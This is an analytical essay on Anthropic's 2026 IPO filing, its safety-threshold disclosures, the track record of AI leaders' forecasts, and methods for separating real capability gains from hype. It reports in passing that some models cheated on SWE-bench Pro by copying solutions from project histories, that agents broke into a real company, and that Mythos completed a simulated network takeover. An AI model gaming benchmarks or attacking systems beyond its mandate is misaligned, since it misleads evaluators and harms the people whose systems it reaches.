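The most quoted number in Anthropic's S-1 is the $40 trillion value of knowledge work. It describes what people did before AI could do much of that work, so it would be the same if AI never improved again. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the filing also cites an outside estimate that spending on AI could have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. Spread evenly over six years, that would be $3.75 trillion a year, less than a tenth of the value of knowledge work. Both numbers show investors how large the opportunity might be, but neither forecasts Anthropic's revenue or commits the company to capturing any particular share of that opportunity.

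Anthropic made a bolder claim about capability. It described an AI that could exceed top human experts, use a computer as any remote worker does, and act on the physical world through robots and laboratory equipment. According to Engadget, it expected such AI to become widely available "within a few years". This closely resembles the "powerful AI" that Amodei said in January could arrive within one to two years. The two forecasts are compatible, since wide availability would come somewhat later than arrival, but the forecast that lawyers reviewed is vaguer. Under *Omnicare*, that forecast still exposes the company to liability if its leaders don't believe it. It is therefore fair evidence that they expect very capable AI within perhaps five years, but poor evidence that they expect it within two.

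Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies routinely warn investors that competitors might get ahead, but it is unusual to name self-improving AI as the way to stay in front. A company's strategy is a present fact, so Anthropic would risk liability if it described one it wasn't pursuing. The filing is therefore among the best evidence that Anthropic's talk of self-improvement is more than publicity, although it would also have appealed to investors excited by fast growth.

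The plan is in tension with Amodei's November essay, which asked for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He can hold both positions if he wants every company to stop before that point but intends to race towards it until they all have to. The positions also conflict less if closing the loop leaves people in charge of the important decisions. Still, investors were buying shares in a company whose chief executive hoped the government would restrict its plan.

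Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Except for admitting outside evaluators, the company treated Amodei's September plan as one for the whole industry to carry out. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that Anthropic released two new versions of its best model on 9 November, the day before it announced a price range for its shares.

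Section 11 makes this passage more informative than it would be in a blog post. If Anthropic had been planning to slow down by itself, it would have expected to lose revenue, which investors would certainly have considered important. Leaving the plan out would have exposed Anthropic to a lawsuit. The S-1 is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic had no such plan when it sold its shares, which is relevant to interpreting Amodei's promise on the day of the listing.

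Shareholders would have had limited power to stop him. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects against profit. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. If Anthropic later decides against a costly pause, it will have a harder time blaming impatient shareholders than most listed companies would, though it could more plausibly cite its need for new capital.

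### How the filing compares with Amodei's speeches

Nolan thought Anthropic's risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz thought they played the danger down "quite a lot". He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary business problem, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with itself.

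The contrast between Amodei's own words and what investors read supports Mowshowitz. In September Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year, and wrote that "we must slow the pace". Investors read that AI "could pose" catastrophic risks, which would be true whether the chance was 25% or one in a million.

Anthropic may have had good legal reasons to leave the numbers out. Nobody could substantiate a figure of 25%, and if a model later injured people, the victims' lawyers would quote it to show that Anthropic had known of the danger. But Anthropic kept its vivid language about the benefits. CNA reports that the company predicted in the draft prospectus that AI would reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. If caution alone had shaped the document, Anthropic would probably have described the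 benefits as flatly as the risks. The difference suggests that it also wanted to reassure investors.

This counts against the theory that Anthropic warns of extinction mainly to attract investors. A company that thought such warnings raised its share price would have put more of them in its prospectus. The same evidence doesn't show that Amodei exaggerates elsewhere, since a frightened chief executive would also want the sale to succeed.

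### The threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's most informative disclosure was a change to one paragraph about its safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. To meet it, the company would have to make in one year the progress it would otherwise make in two. This is a much stricter test than doubling its researchers' productivity, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips or experimental results. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count.

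In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Zinner (2026) compared the wording in successive filings. The September figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress had accelerated by at least 1.5 times |
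| 26 October | S-1 | The company might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the S-1 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the S-1 | "We have met this threshold", judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

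The September estimate was consistent with a doubling, but Anthropic didn't claim one. At most eight weeks later, it told investors a doubling might be imminent, and a week after that, it told them it had met the threshold. The 9 November system card doesn't contradict this, because it covers only one model, and the policy also lets the company meet the threshold by expecting a doubling.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, read the unredacted version of the August report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is below the threshold of 2, so the public wording was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the company was to crossing it. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold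 in July.

Liability probably explains some of the later candour. The change on 2 November from "may not identify" to "had not identified" is the kind that the Alphabet ruling encourages. METR also contributed. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and on 5 November they published an estimate that Anthropic's progress was running at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold looked already crossed. After that, Anthropic could hardly keep telling investors that it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold, and it removed that line on 10 November. The SEC's staff may also have asked questions, but the National Law Review warns that outsiders can't tell which revisions come from the SEC and which from new events or the company's own choice.

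Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Investors therefore learned from a paragraph in a share prospectus that Anthropic had met one of its most important safety thresholds, before the company had explained it to anyone else.

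Suppose there was an 80% chance that leaders who expected their progress to double in speed would disclose this before the sale, since silence would be legally risky. The chance that leaders who didn't expect it would make the same statement might be 20%, since it would impress some investors and be hard to disprove. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so someone who was 50% confident that Anthropic's leaders expected this should become 80% confident. I would assign a ratio that high to few of the company's other statements.

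It is harder to judge whether the leaders are right, because Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also removed forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's public report, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Investors could sue under *Omnicare* if those forecasts contradicted the decision, so the forecasts probably support it, but nobody outside can test them.

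Meeting the threshold might also cost Anthropic money, since its policy can require it to delay a highly capable model. Anthropic wrote on 10 November only that it was "evaluating the implications". An investor could therefore learn that its progress was expected to double in speed, but not whether that would ever require it to stop.

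## How have company leaders' predictions turned out?

Anthropic didn't tell its investors when it expected its progress to double in speed. Company leaders have often been more specific in interviews and essays, and some of the dates they gave have passed, so we can judge how reliable their beliefs are as forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast fairly, a reader has to settle its wording, its deadline and who will judge it before looking at what happened. Even two forecasts from the same interview can require different outcomes. Anthropic's Jack Clark told Axios there was a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He also said it was more likely than not that, by then, a system told to make a better version of itself would do so "completely autonomously". A model that ran the whole training of a successor designed by people would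 arguably fulfil the first forecast but not the second.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual measure for forecasts that give a probability. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

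The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. If Clark believes the chance is 60%, he can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.33 by saying 90% to sound bolder.

Most company leaders give no probability and say only that something "may" or "could" happen. If it doesn't happen, the forecast's squared error is 0.09 if "may" means 30%, and 0.49 if it means 70%. Warnings are even harder to score. In September 2026, Amodei warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express. If September 2027 passes without such damage, he could say that the agents were capable of it but that people had taken precautions.

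The choice of forecasts can also determine how accurate leaders appear, because a critic can pick famous misses and a company can pick hits. One remedy is to include several forecasts made at about the same time, so the table has four that Amodei or Anthropic made between 6 and 10 March 2025.

| Who and when | Forecast or target | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 | Wrong |
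| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | First part right, second part doubtful |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Nearly due |
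| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, "AI is writing essentially all of the code" (he said "may") | March 2026 | Not reached |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Anthropic's models "may" reach its next safety level "this year" | End of 2025 | Right, in Anthropic's own judgment |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
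| Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Anthropic, target for 2026 | Revenue of $30 billion a year | End of 2026 | Reached eight months early |
| Clark, May 2026 | Over 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about the safety level is much less famous than the one about code. He said Anthropic might need stricter safeguards in 2025, and the company introduced them two months later, in May. This forecast was easier than most because he had good information about his own company's tests, and Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were needed.

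### Who writes the code

Amodei made his forecast about code at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, took him to mean the whole industry's code and disagreed the next day, saying that AI might write 20% to 30% of it (Fortune, 2025).

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked the forecast about seven months after Amodei made it. He counted only Anthropic's code, which he considered the charitable reading. A participant in *Dario Amodei*, an online discussion of the forecast, doubted that this reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies whose programming is routine. But Anthropic also has extra reasons to use its own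 product.

Greenblatt estimated from public statements and private conversations that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. A few teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful piece of code, including single-use scripts, would bring the company's share closer to 90%, but he didn't think most listeners had understood Amodei that way.

Amodei judged his own forecast more leniently. In an interview that autumn with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave the forecast an F when The Information asked how it had held up after six months.

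Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically, not typed by people. The true share may therefore have been close to 90%. Greenblatt had guessed that Anthropic would need nine to 15 months from the original forecast, and May was the fourteenth month.

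Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast after a year and concluded that Amodei's main error was oversimplifying. That seems fair about the direction he predicted, but he also gave a date and missed it. Krishna gave no date, and his range was far too low for Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether it was too low for the industry, because most companies' code is private.

Greenblatt read Amodei's "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months. Because the prediction failed, that would give Amodei a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Greenblatt also estimated that he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit. A one-bit lead means he gave the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei did, a likelihood ratio of 2. For example, if Greenblatt had given failure an 80% chance, against Amodei's 35%,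 the ratio would be 2.3. This is a reason to trust Amodei's short-term forecasts somewhat less, but not to ignore them.

Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei hadn't clearly admitted the miss. Anthropic asks the public to trust what it says about dangerous capabilities, and it gains commercially if people think its forecasts come true. He recommended trusting precise figures in the company's technical reports more than its chief executive's offhand remarks.

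The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress. AI can easily produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, which raises its share without adding much value. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of the code. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Even if that estimate was somewhat high, Greenblatt may have been too pessimistic.

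### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic published several versions of its forecast of powerful AI in March 2025, and they differ in strength.

| Where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Website summary of its advice to the White House | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| The advice itself | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| The opening of the same advice | It "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
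| Amodei at the event on 10 March | Two, three or "maybe four years", with 70% to 80% confidence | March 2029 |

The firm date comes from the summary on Anthropic's website, which cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as its source. But in January 2026 Amodei said he had written in that essay that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out", which rules out almost nothing. Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously about 2026 in its submission than in the summary, but in the submission's introduction it expressed certainty about the period up to January 2029.

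If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the website forecast will have been wrong and Amodei's spoken forecast right. A fair critic would score both, but the spoken one is better because it has a probability and a final date. The advice to the White House also contains a forecast that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, which should be easier to check.

Greenblatt tried to make the website forecast testable in a second analysis for Redwood Research in autumn 2025. He proposed calling it clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of three things at the start of July 2027: carry out AI research with almost no human help, do the remote work of most scientific laboratories, or do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He took "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%. Lower scores are better,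 and Anthropic will score 0.25 either way, while Greenblatt will score 0.88 if powerful AI arrives in time and less than 0.01 if it doesn't.

He also worked out what would have to happen along the way. By March 2026, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast. By June it would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks, and by September at tasks that take many months. It would fully automate research engineering in December, and powerful AI would follow in March 2027.

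Anthropic's staff estimated that they were producing four times the output, which, if roughly right, would put them ahead of the first of these milestones. The later ones look much further off. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, if the trend in METR's tests held, AI could become able to do tasks that take a person days that year and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Greenblatt's schedule had AI already doing two-week tasks by then, and he thought real work inside a company was harder than METR's tests.

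According to Amodei and Anthropic's filings, progress has sped up since June, so the June estimate may be out of date. But in October Anthropic told investors that AI of this kind would become widely available "within a few years", and a company that expected it within months would not normally describe it that way. The early-2027 date will probably be missed, though 6% now looks too low given that Anthropic says its progress is doubling in speed.

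Amodei thinks his longer record is good. In early 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he might not have predicted how well it would do at coding. An error of a year or two is small for a theory he has held since 2017, but it is as long as the whole forecast when he says that powerful AI could be one to two years away.

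### Entry-level jobs

In mid-2025, Big Technology reported Amodei's forecast that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In May, he had told Axios that it could take one to five years, so nobody can call the forecast false before May 2030.

The evidence so far shows a smaller effect in the direction he predicted. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap between groups doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of those jobs. Some employers may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

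Some of Amodei's later remarks sound softer, but he seems to have changed his emphasis rather than his forecast. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company* quotes him saying that when Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", or even more, to supervise it and do the hardest 10%. He had said much the same in March 2025, before the jobs forecast. He thought then that AI would make programmers more productive as long as it needed them for some tasks, but that it would eventually take over those tasks too. In September 2026 he still listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks.

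If his theory is right, employment would suffer little until shortly before the jobs disappear. That makes the theory hard to test early, because steady employment in 2026 fits both his view and the view that AI will never replace most office workers.

### OpenAI's agents and its research intern

Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did start doing real work in software. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, and Greenblatt estimated that its share had reached about half by October.

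Altman said "may", so he could claim to have been right whatever happened. The second part of his forecast is doubtful even at Anthropic, where employees estimated in autumn 2025 that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%.

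In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might totally fail. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI set this goal, defined success and measured the result. Altman had named a date but no test an outsider could apply, so the company had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as an intern. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, but these tasks were shorter than the ones in OpenAI's definition.

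The claim is still some evidence of progress, because OpenAI's staff would have known if its models had achieved little in research, and some of them have talked to journalists before. But meeting the goal on time is weaker evidence of Altman's foresight than a correct forecast of something OpenAI didn't control, because OpenAI could move staff and chips to the project if it fell behind. The 2028 goal will be a better test if OpenAI publishes its criteria beforehand and lets someone else apply them.

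### Musk's dates for AGI

Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within one or two years. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

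Musk's first two deadlines have passed. Shortly after the second, Anthropic reported that its best models were still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. In 2026 Musk expected AGI to be about as far away as he had in 2024, so he has pushed his date back nearly as fast as time has passed. A forecaster who keeps doing this will eventually be right if AGI ever arrives, but will deserve little credit for it.

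However, Musk's 2020 forecast seemed stranger at the time than it does now. Anyone who dismissed it and expected little from AI by 2025 was also badly wrong.

### Forecasts that were too low

Company leaders have also underestimated AI. Anthropic aimed to reach a revenue rate of $30 billion a year by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. The target was ambitious, since it required revenue to grow almost sevenfold in 17 months, from a rate of nearly $4.5 billion a year in July 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the rate was more than twice the target.

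OpenAI made the opposite mistake. Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and users. OpenAI was behind its internal targets again at the end of the year, and Anthropic had meanwhile overtaken it in sales to businesses. Leaders may foresee how much customers will spend on AI without knowing which company will get the money. Targets also differ from forecasts, since a company may set a target low to be sure of beating it or high to make its staff work harder.

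Independent experts have tended to underestimate progress in the technology itself. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave AI an average 8.6% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The experts' average forecast scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, both much worse than Amodei's 0.42 for the code. In 2026 the institute found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

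Even Greenblatt, who had been right about Anthropic's code, underestimated how fast AI would improve. Based on the trend in autumn 2025, he expected AI to complete 16-hour software tasks from METR's tests about half the time by the end of 2026. By June 2026, METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours at that success rate.

An outsider who distrusts the companies' forecasts can't simply adopt the experts' instead, because the experts' best-known errors come from expecting things too late, while the company leaders' come from expecting them too early.

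### Which kinds of forecast go wrong

The errors seem to depend on how much a prediction requires besides a better model. Forecasts of benchmark scores require nothing else, and progress has outpaced even trends that looked optimistic. The share of code that AI writes also depends on whether engineers change how they work, and Amodei's prediction was at least several months early. For AI to affect a company's earnings, managers must reorganise the business too, and this effect has come more slowly still. No deadline has passed yet for predictions of large social effects, such as the loss of half of entry-level jobs.

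Suppose a forecast of job losses will come true only if four things happen on time: models improve, companies buy them, managers reorganise work, and employers cut jobs instead of producing more. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all four is only 41%. A leader who is right to be 80% confident that models will improve will be much too confident about job losses if he forgets the other steps.

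Revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It depends on customers as well as models, yet Anthropic's target was too low. One explanation is that customers can start paying for a tool long before it changes their productivity.

This pattern is based on very few cases. Eight of the eleven forecasts and targets in the table have been settled at least in part. Two of those concern the same code, two are Musk's, and in two more the company judged its own success. Someone guessing at random would get five or more out of eight right 36% of the time. None of the eight came with a probability, so calculating a Brier score for the leaders would require guessing what probabilities they had in mind.

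Greenblatt has asked Anthropic for forecasts three to 12 months ahead with clear criteria, for example about which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone. He praises Amodei for making some specific forecasts, and worries that executives will respond to criticism by making none. A forecast with a date, even one that turns out wrong, gives the public more information than a statement that AGI is coming soon.

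## How can a real advance in capability be told from hype?

Readers can start checking a claim about what a model can already do as soon as a company announces it, but they can't score a forecast until its deadline.

### Four tests

Suppose Northlight announces a "breakthrough in drug discovery". The claim may be true, but it is too vague to disprove. Northlight could make it more convincing by passing four tests, each harder than the last.

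| Test | What would pass it |
|---|---|
| The claim is specific enough to fail | Northlight claims that its model designs molecules that stick to a named protein in at least eight of ten attempts |
| Outsiders reproduced it | A university laboratory makes the molecules and gets the same success rate |
| Conditions resembled real use | A drug company gets similar results on its own unsolved problems, with its usual staff and budget |
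| It changed an outcome someone pays for | The drug company gets a medicine to patients sooner or more cheaply |

A real advance may not change outcomes for years, because drug trials are slow. The lack of a new medicine would therefore be only weak evidence against Northlight's claim. A vague claim is more suspicious, since a company with good results can usually describe them precisely.

Sales of a model don't show that it improves outcomes, because businesses also buy tools that turn out not to help them. Improvement in the customers' own results is better evidence.

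Anthropic has made a claim much like Northlight's. It announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The claim is specific, and two outside laboratories tested the designs, although Anthropic reported the results itself. A protein that binds to its target would still need much more development to become a medicine.

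### Models withheld as dangerous

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. It withheld the largest version because people might use it to write fake news or impersonate others. Two recent Brown University graduates built a similar model and published it in August. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers found the full model's texts only slightly more credible than those of a version half its size that was already public, scoring them 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

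GPT-2 was a real advance, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on its successors. But OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse GPT-2, and had not said what result would show that this worry was mistaken. Sceptics can reasonably remember this when a company withholds another model.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Withholding a model usually prevents outsiders from checking what it can do, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access and ran its own tests.

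The hardest test that Mythos passed was a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

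UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos was about as good as its rivals on easier, separate hacking tasks. The two results are compatible, because small differences at each step add up over a long attack. A test of single steps would barely distinguish a model that succeeds 93% of the time from one that succeeds 96.3% of the time, but if neither can retry, the first will finish all 32 steps in about 10% of attempts and the second in about 30%.

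The simulation was easier than many real attacks because no defenders were watching the network and the test did not penalize Mythos for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. By itself, that is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

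In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this might be a one-time jump.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so at least some AI systems can attack a real company. In late October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* that testers and friendly hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and that there had been no major damage. Companies pay such people to find flaws, so AI may already be changing a valuable outcome even if criminals have done little with it.

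GPT-2's harmlessness is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Mythos. The evidence about GPT-2 in 2019 was OpenAI's stated concern and some impressive samples of text, whereas in 2026 the public had measurements of Mythos by a government body that does not sell the model.

### Two scores on the same day

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, carried out both tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run.

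| How much Astra reasoned | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The Standard harness handicapped Astra by letting it carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so Astra could keep using earlier work.

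The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers can get from Astra using OpenAI's own memory features. It is arguably also fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember their previous moves. On 96% of levels, Astra with this harness and maximum reasoning needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

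Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the Standard harness, as The Next Web explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitting that it had made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is eight times Sol's score rather than 13 times. That is still a large improvement, so the error didn't justify dismissing Astra as hype.

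OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model a "meaningful step change". In its own report, ARC Prize is similarly enthusiastic but says it does not claim Astra is AGI. ARC's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which a manager's working day usually lacks. Nobody pays for solved ARC puzzles, so the scores are evidence of a new ability but only weak evidence of its economic value.

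### Faulty yardsticks

A benchmark can also be wrong. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software projects, and it grades their work with hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it over SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, because models had seen some of the older benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation.

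An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

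Broken tasks can make models look worse or better than they are. A hidden test may require a detail that the instructions never mentioned, so a model can write working code and still fail. Other tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete solution. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, which is close to OpenAI's result. Without the tasks that are too easy to pass, the engineers' figure falls from 34.1% to about 25%.

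The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The later score is suspiciously high because, by the count of engineers who reviewed the tasks, a model that passed every sound task and every task that was too easy would score only about 75%. The other five or so percentage points must come from tasks the engineers considered unfair. The models may have guessed well, or the engineers may have been too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

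But the broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. In the worst case, the earlier model passed none of them and the later model passed all of them. Even then, the pass rate on the sound tasks would have doubled from 35% to 70%, which would be real progress unless the later model had copied or memorised those solutions too. The headline figure of 80.3% is unreliable, but that doesn't mean the models didn't improve.

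### An enzyme that someone already knew

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had made a biological discovery with only "high-level direction" from its scientists. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Claude's agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports for scientists to review. One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

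Anthropic has better evidence for some parts of its claim than for others. Its scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme was active, and outside experts had not reviewed the paper, when Amodei wrote on X that the discovery might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who found the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

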